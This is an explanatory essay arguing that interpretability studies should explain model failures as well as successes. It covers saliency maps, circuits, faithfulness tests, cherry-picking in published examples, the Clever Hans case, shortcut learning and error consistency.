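# Why interpretability studies should explain model failures and not only successes

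## Explanation methods and the argument for examining failures

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out why trained models produce their outputs. Any technique for doing this is called an explanation method, whether it lays a heatmap over a photograph or analyzes the model's internal parts. Studies tend to illustrate their findings with a handful of examples, often ones the model got right. Some researchers now argue that this leaves out the more informative evidence, and that a study claiming to explain a model should also explain its mistakes and the correct answers it reached for bad reasons.

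### Classifiers and their tests

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease". Engineers train it on examples paired with the right answer, called the label, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers measure its performance on examples held back from training, called the test set.

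An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data. An external test is more demanding because it uses data from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider careful measurement most important in external tests.

Medical classifiers usually output a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Four outcomes are then possible. A true positive is a sick patient whom the model flags, and a false negative is a sick patient whom it misses. A true negative is a healthy patient whom it passes, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags. Two ratios sum these up:

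- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of sick patients the model catches;
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of healthy patients it correctly passes.

*AI-Based CXR First Reading*, a study of chest X-ray software, reports a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.81 on newly arriving films. The software therefore missed 23 of every 100 abnormal films and raised a false alarm on 19 of every 100 normal ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless major operations for each one that a patient needed.

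AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because only the ranking matters, Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then come near the threshold for surgery.

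The X-ray software's AUC fell from 0.94 in a retrospective test to 0.84 on 4,752 films in prospective use. These figures don't show why it fell, and explanation methods are supposed to help find such causes.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input that marks the parts that, according to some method, mattered most to the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods for making these maps. It works on convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers scan the picture with many small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a coarse grid for each detector, and each cell records how strongly that detector responded in that region of the picture.

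1. Run the image through the network, choose a class such as "tiger cat", and take the network's raw score for that class.
2. For every cell of every grid, compute how much the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly (the gradient). Average these numbers over each grid, which gives one weight per detector.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, and set negative values to zero, since those regions probably count towards some other class.
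4. Stretch the result to the size of the picture and colour it in.

In symbols, if y is the class score and Aₖ is the grid of detector k, the weight αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid, and the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The technique can be applied to failures as well as successes, because the user can choose any class in the first step, including one the model got wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues took images that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, had misclassified, and drew one map for the correct class and another for the class the model had predicted. Some of the errors came from images that could reasonably carry either label.

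### What a circuit is and how researchers test it

Saliency maps show which regions of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. Researchers try to explain this with a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph, with components of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

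The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another, and the circuit they propose for this task uses 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

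To test the circuit, the researchers switched off the other heads. Setting their outputs to zero gave noisy results, because later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual level of activity. So they replaced each output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and wipes out the information about who is who. They then ran the reduced network and compared its score for "Mary" with its score for "John", averaged over many sentences. If the gap is about as large as in the full model, the circuit passes. (It failed some of the harder tests in the same study, and the network's other main type of layer stayed on throughout.)

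The full model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences, so an average over them is almost entirely an average over correct answers.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be wrong even when it makes sense to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible.

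They illustrate the gap with an invented heatmap for text. When the model is right, the map highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. People using this system would make better decisions because they would distrust answers with odd-looking maps. Yet every map would be a false explanation. The system would still score well in a user study that measured only people's performance.

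*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a more direct test, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a map that barely changes can reveal little about the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports that some popular methods do badly on such checks. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper-looking variant of Grad-CAM, behaves essentially like an edge detector, tracing outlines in the picture more or less regardless of the model.

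That result is a problem for the VGG-16 error analysis, because Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM for it. They concluded that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations, which is a judgement of plausibility. They tested faithfulness separately, by covering patches of an image and checking whether the patches that changed the score were the ones the map had marked. The rank correlations were low, at 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM, though both were higher than those of the rival methods.

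Perfect faithfulness may be unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs. They argue that researchers should therefore measure degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for single counterexamples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats this measurement as an open problem because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

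Faithfulness testing is also inconsistent in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three major conferences, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. About a quarter of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had either skipped the test or assumed its result.

### The argument in four steps

A few terms make the argument easier to state. An error is an output that differs from the correct answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with the label in the data but is no part of what the model's makers want it to detect. A failure is either an error or a correct answer reached through a shortcut. The argument then runs:

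1. Authors usually choose the examples they publish, so the examples say little about the typical case.
2. A correct answer fits more than one account of how the model works.
3. Errors and shortcut-driven successes tell those accounts apart.
4. Explanation methods can show why such cases arise.

Therefore, studies that explain a model should explain its failures too.

A showcase example, one that researchers picked without stating a sampling rule, proves that a method can produce a sensible explanation at least once, but not how often it does so. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a critique of explanation methods in genomics, print a map that highlights a known protein-binding site beside one that misses, and report that misses are far more common for most of the proteins they tested. A defender of showcase examples can reply that they are only illustrations, and that the real evidence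 is in the averages a study reports alongside them.

In the Mary and John example, the rule "name the person who appears only once" gives "Mary", but so does the cruder rule "name whoever came first", so the model's correct answer doesn't show which rule it uses. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through shortcuts. This contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much work on faithfulness, that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. An obvious objection is that a varied test set rules out many of the rival accounts anyway. For example, if the first clause says "John and Mary" instead, the cruder rule wrongly gives "John".

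Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With equal numbers of doctors and nurses, a rule based only on gender would correctly label about 85% of such pictures. This rule would agree with one based on, say, equipment when the picture shows a male doctor, but the two rules may disagree when it shows a female doctor. The trained model labelled several female doctors as nurses, and these errors provided information about its rule that the correctly labelled male doctors could not.

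Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to circuits. If the full model wrongly answers "John" and the proposed circuit correctly answers "Mary", the circuit has done the task better than the model but has left out whatever caused the model's error. A test that rewards the correct name will count this in the circuit's favour. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against judging faithfulness by the correct answers, arguing that wrong predictions need interpreting just as much as right ones. But errors may cluster where the model is nearly undecided, and there a small inaccuracy can lead even a good explanation to a different answer from the model's.

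Correct answers that rely on shortcuts are harder to use than errors because the output alone looks fine. If a model identifies one male doctor by his haircut and another by his stethoscope, both labels count as correct. Researchers have to look inside the model or alter the picture to find the shortcut, so for these cases the argument depends heavily on the claim that explanation methods work.

In the doctor and nurse example, Grad-CAM maps lit up on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers responded by adding male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, compared with 82% at test time for the original. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that explanations might reveal attributes that a bias metric misses because nobody thought to list them.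 Their more striking cases support this less than they seem to. One is a hiring system that rejected clerks who had not mentioned floor-buffing, but it was uncovered by an investigation of hiring practices, with no explanation method credited. People also already know to look for gender bias, the fault in the doctor and nurse example. The most serious objection to the whole argument is that explanation methods often miss faults that nobody suspected.

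Even if that objection holds, hand-picked examples would still be poor evidence about the typical case, and errors would still help distinguish between explanations that fit the successes equally well. Researchers would therefore still have good reason to publish their models' failures and test explanations against them, but less reason to expect a heatmap to show what caused a failure.

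## How examples are chosen in published studies

The argument's first step is that authors usually choose the examples they publish. The best evidence on this comes from genomics, where researchers train models to predict what a stretch of DNA does and then use explanation methods to find which letters of the sequence mattered to the prediction.

### A count of 3,575 genomics papers

Zhou and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for abstracts that contained a term for explanation (such as "interpretability" or "saliency"), a term for genomics and a term for machine learning. They found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, too many for people to read, so they used one of Google's Gemini language models. For each paper, it recorded how many explanation methods the authors used, how they checked the results, how many successes they showed and whether they reported any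 misses. A success is a case where the explanation agreed with established biology, and a miss is one where it didn't. The DNA model's prediction may have been correct in either case. The language model then checked its own answers against each paper.

One of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time, averaged over four questions. Agreement was 99% on whether a paper reported misses, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the answers are the same.

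Of the studies reviewed, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on a person's judgment of whether the output made sense, and only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments to check it. Most papers showed between one and three successes and typically did not report whether other cases had been examined or whether any explanation had failed.

The count doesn't prove that anyone hid bad results, because an author who made two maps and printed both gets the same count as one who made fifty and printed the best two. A low count also doesn't always mean there is little evidence, since under the coding rules a paper that prints three good maps alongside statistics for thousands of sequences has three successes.

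The rules also suggest how misses can go unreported without dishonesty. Zhou and colleagues gave the language model a worked example about a study that applied an explanation method to two rare cell types. The method highlighted genes that were not known to be markers. The researchers presented these genes as possible discoveries, and the correct coding is that they reported no misses. If researchers can always present an unexpected result as a discovery, a whole literature can report very few misses even though every author is sincere.

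### Reviews of other fields

The same pattern appears outside genomics. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers, and user studies in 22%.

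The share of papers that relied only on anecdotes was falling over those years, and practice had probably been worse before. An earlier review by Nunes and Jannach found that just 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 included any evaluation beyond toy examples. Even among the papers that measured something, most measured only one or two of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues say a good explanation should have. One of the most popular was coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe, so these papers were often measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

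The results look worse in a newer review, Saarela and Podgorelec's *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), which covered 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024. More than 58% of the articles did not evaluate their explanations. About 20% relied on anecdotal evidence, 19% used some kind of metric and 8% asked experts, with some overlap. However, these articles mostly applied existing methods to practical problems such as cancer diagnosis, while Nauta and colleagues counted papers that introduced new methods, which researchers have more reason to test, so the two reviews can't show whether practice got better or worse after 2020.

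In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 128 papers that tested explanations on people among 18,254 on explainable AI, or 0.7%. They read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and they did not search for "user study", so the true share is higher, perhaps much higher. Testing on people is also only one way to evaluate an explanation, so the other 99% of papers did not all rely on showcase examples. Almost all the papers they read that had no human test reported how well the algorithm performed, and some added a few sample outputs.

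### A benchmark with known answers

Selected examples would do little harm if they resembled the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do with a benchmark on transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. Each protein tends to bind to a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. The models had to predict whether a given protein binds to a given sequence. A public database records where the motif lies in more than 88,000 sequences, so the researchers could compare the maps with laboratory results instead of their own intuition.

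They picked five proteins to test different things:

- CTCF and MAX have long, clear motifs, and any decent explanation method should find them.
- GATA1 has a motif of only about six letters, which tests how precisely a method can locate it.
- SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model might do well on either by tallying letters without learning the motif.

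They then trained three different models on each protein and applied five explanation methods to each model. One method, in silico mutagenesis, alters the letters of the sequence and records how much the model's output changes. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input.

The methods mostly disagreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues ranked the positions in each sequence by importance and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if two methods agree perfectly and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The best pair, in silico mutagenesis and LIME, averaged 0.373, and the worst pair averaged −0.021. They also compared each method's 20 most important positions, dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest average for any pair was 0.494, equivalent to sharing about 13 of the 20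 positions.

To compare a map with the known binding site, the researchers took the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped with the site. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, even though MAX was supposed to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, the great majority of maps had an overlap close to zero with every method. Yet the model's predictions were correct about 87% of the time for SP1 and 85% for TBP, and good-looking maps were still easy to find.

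Near-zero overlap doesn't show what went wrong. If the model was counting Gs and Cs, a faithful map need not mark the motif. Zhou and colleagues also masked the letters that each map ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP the model's output barely changed, so the maps had not located what the model relied on. But a model that relies on the makeup of the whole sequence may not depend on any small set of letters. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Whichever was at fault here, a reader who saw only three well-aligned SP1 maps would have the wrong idea of what an SP1 map usually looks like.

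### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a method gives a convincing map in one case out of ten, and an author looks at 100 cases. The probability of finding at least three convincing maps is one minus the probability of finding none, one or two:

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ ≈ 0.998

So the author can almost certainly fill a figure with three good maps. If the author draws three cases at random instead, the probability that all three are good is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

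| How often the method gives a convincing map | Chance of finding at least three among 100 cases | Chance that three random cases are all convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 32% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 12.5% |
| 9 in 10 | almost 100% | 72.9% |

What matters to the reader is how far three good maps should shift their opinion of the method. If the author picked them from 100, they should shift it hardly at all, because a method that works nine times in ten and one that works one time in ten would both almost certainly yield them. If the author drew them at random, three good maps are 729 times as likely to come from the better method. (The calculation assumes that cases succeed or fail independently, which maps of similar sequences may not.)

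Even when chosen at random, three examples are weak evidence of how a method usually performs. A method that produces a good map 37% of the time will still produce three out of three about once in twenty tries. An author who wants to show usual performance needs a statistic over many cases.

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that cherry-picking can be unintentional. They attribute this partly to the appeal of visualisation, since "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension", whether or not it is faithful. A researcher who looks through dozens of maps will remember the one that made sense and be tempted to treat the others as noise. Morcos and Leavitt advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to show where an example lies in the distribution of all cases.

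### Rules for choosing examples

An author could address this by choosing examples according to a stated rule, which helps unless the rule itself selects the best cases.

Researchers who study language models often break a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features. One language model then describes each feature in words, based on a sample of texts that activate it, and another scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. The ten features with the highest scores can change with the sample, so choosing them as examples is less objective than it looks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with new random samples of text, aiming for about 250 features from each of two models and using four ways of scoring. For three of the four, the ten or twenty best features from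 one sample overlapped with the best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores varied much less between samples. A feature may therefore reach the top ten largely because of a lucky sample, and a figure that shows only the top ten will make the descriptions look better than they are.

Authors can also choose the rule for selecting examples after seeing the results. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. One decision can have many such explanations. Their definition requires the provider to first fix the models, the explanation methods and a criterion for ranking the results. The provider then cherry-picks by presenting anything other than the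 top-ranked explanation.

In their worked example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. If the criterion is to change the fewest features, the best explanation is that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. A bank that would rather not mention gender can switch to a different standard criterion, the shortest overall distance after putting all the features on a common scale. The best explanation is then that she would have got the loan if she had earned €1,000 more, held a permanent job and been a year older.

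Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations can be hard to tell from others, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation in how people generate explanations often affects the standard quality measures more than cherry-picking does. An outsider would have great difficulty detecting it. They conclude that constraining the procedure in advance is better than looking for manipulation afterwards. They studied the choice between explanations of a single case, and an author who can also choose the case has more freedom. Zhou and colleagues make a simpler request, that authors state how they selected any example they show.

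### Examples as illustrations and existence proofs

Some authors show selected examples without claiming that the examples are typical. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, handled individual prompts. They call their cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and concede that the cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample". They also give a rough success rate, which most of the genomics papers left out. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, it would succeed on all of three randomly drawn prompts less than 2% of the time.

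Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their method suggested that the model first works out "Texas" internally. To test this, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Without this intervention, they would have had little more than a sensible-looking diagram. The result is good evidence that the "Texas" step affects the answer to this prompt. It doesn't show that the step is the only process involved, and they found that the model also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

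Proving that something exists is most useful when there was reason to doubt it. Morcos and Leavitt consider existence a weak finding in general, but make an exception when strong prior evidence pointed the other way. Rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku may come close to this exception. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line, which would be natural for a model that produces text one word at a time. They found instead that features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line, and that changing these features changed how the line ended. One well-tested example like this is enough to refute the view that language models never plan ahead.

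An example of a model planning words in a poem doesn't show how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the tool failed to detect the plan. An example also can't show that a mechanism matters much to the model as a whole. Morcos and Leavitt describe a well-known study that found a single neuron tracking sentiment in a text model. When other researchers disabled that neuron, the model could detect sentiment nearly as well as before.

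Lindsey and colleagues go further and argue that case studies are the best way to judge an explanation method, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. That seems fair for a tool that suggests hypotheses, if someone then tests them by other means, as Lindsey and colleagues did with interventions. But their argument is a poor defence of the typical genomics paper, in which researchers offered the map itself as evidence and rarely ran a laboratory experiment.

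The same limits apply to anyone who publishes failures. If a method works nine times out of ten, a critic who looks at 100 cases has a 99.8% chance of finding at least three failures, and could present them as typical. Including a few failures in a paper shows readers more of what can go wrong, but they still won't know how often it does unless the authors say how they chose the cases and how many they examined.

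## Wrong answers, and right answers for the wrong reason

Even randomly chosen examples can mislead readers if they are drawn only from cases the model got right, because a correct answer fits more than one account of how the model works. This is the second step of the argument, and testing it requires a more exact idea of how a model can fail.

### Kinds of failure

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check medical AI systems. It distinguishes single errors from failure modes, which are conditions under which a model fails repeatedly, such as poor lighting in photographs of skin.

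Liu and colleagues also suggest treating some correct outputs as errors. For example, a system might diagnose skin cancer by detecting the marks that surgeons draw on the skin. It would correctly diagnose a marked cancer from a photograph, but Liu and colleagues would still call this an algorithmic error because the flawed process makes future errors likely. The system might, for instance, miss a cancer that nobody has marked.

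Their reason is sound, but using one word for wrong answers and for right answers reached for the wrong reason hides a practical difference, since only the wrong answers are easy to count. "Failure" is therefore a clearer word for the two together.

The surgeon's mark is a spurious feature, and a rule that relies on it is a shortcut that works only while marks and cancers occur together.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy task to show that shortcuts differ from overfitting. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could have succeeded by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and it learned to use location.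 It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

An overfitted model has memorised details of its training examples, and an ordinary test set will reveal this. A model that relies on a shortcut passes the ordinary test because the spurious feature is correlated with the label there too. It fails only on data where that correlation doesn't hold.

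Some errors have nothing to do with shortcuts. Some come from label noise, or mistakes in the labels. If a radiologist recorded a diseased lung as healthy, a model that detects the disease will appear to have made an error. Other errors occur because the relevant evidence is faint or ambiguous. Even a model that relies on the right evidence can miss a thin sliver of air beside a lung, and so can a radiologist. A single error is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until somebody has checked the label and looked for a pattern among similar errors.

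### The horse that seemed to count

Reliance on shortcuts is often called the Clever Hans effect, as in the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026). Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, and Hans seemed able to add, read, spell and name the day of the week. In September 1904, a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the zoo looked for signals from the questioners and found none.

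In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that solved the puzzle. He showed the horse number cards, and Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. For sums, two people each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so that neither knew the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the tests knowing the answer.

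These results showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but not how. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, and Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Tests with smaller blinders had given unclear results because Hans tried to peer around them. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number of taps, von Osten unknowingly jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped.

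Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans for 13 taps but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times.

Before these experiments, nearly every correct answer was consistent with both "Hans can add" and "Hans watches the questioner". Hans also made plenty of errors, but his admirers explained them away. When he answered that two and two make three, some people took it for a joke, and an education expert saw such errors as a sign of independence or even humour. The errors became informative only once Pfungst had a rival explanation. One regular questioner, Schillings, did a series of 31 tests while concentrating well, and every error was one tap too few. In a later series of 40, when he was nervous and easily distracted, about two-thirds of the errors were one tap too many. The timing of Schillings's head movements explains this pattern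 far better than mistakes in the horse's arithmetic would.

Hans also had showcase examples. The most impressive were those in which he was right and the questioner was wrong, and Pfungst could find records of only seven. In one, a count asked for the date, believing it was the 7th, and Hans correctly tapped eight times. Poor concentration usually produced one tap too many, and Pfungst thought this very probably explained the eighth tap, which would otherwise suggest that the horse knew the date.

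The lesson for animal research, according to Beran (2012) in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, is that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. This rule separates the cue from the correct answer, which ordinary tests of AI models often fail to do. Pathak and colleagues note that randomly splitting a dataset into a training set and a test set leaves the same biases in both. This is like testing Hans again with von Osten standing beside him.

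Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a principle from animal psychology, advising researchers never to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This is a sensible default for assigning the burden of proof, but a model that passes a test may have the ability even when a shortcut would explain its success.

### A rule that is right 87.5% of the time

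A model can give many correct answers for the wrong reason, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 chest films, of which 500 show a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. A drain appears in 400 of the films with a collapsed lung and in 25 of the healthy ones, where it might remain after successful treatment. The model labels a film "collapsed lung" if it shows a drain and "healthy" if it doesn't.

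| Type of film | Number | Answer from the lung | Answer from the drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 400 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 100 | Collapsed | Healthy |
| Healthy lung, drain | 25 | Healthy | Collapsed |
| Healthy lung, no drain | 475 | Healthy | Healthy |

The drain rule is right on 875 of the 1,000 films, or 87.5%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%, which could look respectable in a published study. But it misses all 100 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain, the people who most need a diagnosis.

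A model that reads the lung perfectly would give the same answers on all 875 of those films, so publishing them with the model's outputs would not show readers which rule the model uses. The two rules give different answers only on the other 125 films.

Overall accuracy may not distinguish the two models. A model that read the lung perfectly would score 100%, but a real model that reads the lung might also score 87.5% because it misses faint collapses and raises some false alarms. The two models would then differ only in which films they got wrong.

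Errors can be ambiguous too. If doctors tend to leave small collapses to heal without a drain, many of the 100 missed films will show a small collapse. A model that missed them might be relying on drains, or it might be poor at detecting small collapses. The 25 false alarms are stronger evidence that the model relies on drains, because poor detection of small collapses wouldn't cause it to report a collapse in a healthy lung. Researchers could also edit the drain out of a film and see whether the output changes, much as Pfungst tested his explanation by moving his head on purpose.

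A more serious problem arises if every collapsed lung in the data has a drain and no healthy lung does. The drain rule would then be right on every film, leaving no errors to explain. The stars and moons had the same perfect link between location and label. Researchers who study only the errors in an ordinary test set will not detect such a shortcut. They need to find or make cases in which the feature does not match the label, such as a collapsed lung without a drain.

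Another test is to remove the evidence the model is supposed to use. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) describes this test for models that answer questions about pictures. Some models achieved fairly high accuracy without seeing the pictures. If the answer to most questions like "Is there a dog in the picture?" is "yes", a model can do well on them by always saying yes. A high score without the picture shows that a model can pass the benchmark by using a shortcut, although a model that sees the picture may still use the picture.

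### Comparing systems by their errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to compare two systems by which cases they get wrong. Their measure, error consistency, takes four steps:

1. Give both systems the same cases and record whether each answer is right or wrong.
2. Find the observed agreement, which is the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong.
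3. Work out how much agreement chance would produce. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
4. Subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, and divide the result by the most it could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means the systems agree as often as chance would predict, a negative score means they agree less often, and 1 means they get exactly the same cases wrong.

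The correction matters because accurate systems often agree even if they have nothing in common. If the drain rule and the imperfect lung reader are both right 87.5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.875² + 0.125², or about 78%, of the films. Now suppose that each misreads 125 of 1,000 films, and that 70 of those errors fall on the same films. Each model is then wrong alone on 55 films, so they disagree on 110 and agree on 890. Error consistency is (0.89 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.5. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), when two systems are equally accurate, we would expect a score of 0.5 if the second copied the first half the time and otherwise answered independently.

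In one experiment, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested people and neural networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average error consistency was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, had an error consistency of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. This suggests that CORnet-S failed in much the same way as ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

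A high score is weaker evidence that two systems work the same way than a low score is that they work differently. Systems that make identical errors may still work differently, just as two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different steps. A low score can also mislead. Klein and colleagues show that two systems with very different accuracies can't score highly, and that the score is always 0 if exactly one of them is perfect. If both are perfect, there are no errors to compare, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

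The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. When they reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. A handful of published errors is therefore far too few for this kind of comparison.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This matters for questions with several possible answers, though not for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where only one answer can be wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) created a version that treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. They found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. Agreement between two such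 models is therefore less reassuring, because they may share the same mistake.

### Features that are hard to classify

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what a model's makers want it to detect, which is not always clear. Geirhos and colleagues accept in their account of shortcut learning that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so films from these machines are more likely to show very sick patients. Suppose a model can recognise these films. If its job is to detect pneumonia, the type of machine is a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between variation caused by disease and irrelevant variation from other sources. But if the model's job is to predict which patients will die within a month, the type of machine is useful information,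 because it shows that somebody judged the patient too ill to move.

A model's purpose doesn't determine how reliable a feature is. If a hospital began using portable machines for everyone during an epidemic, their use would predict death less well, even though it was legitimate for a model to rely on it. If most hospitals save portable machines for their sickest patients, a pneumonia model that relies on them may do well at many hospitals. Passing an external test is therefore good evidence against shortcuts peculiar to one hospital, but weaker evidence against those that many hospitals share.

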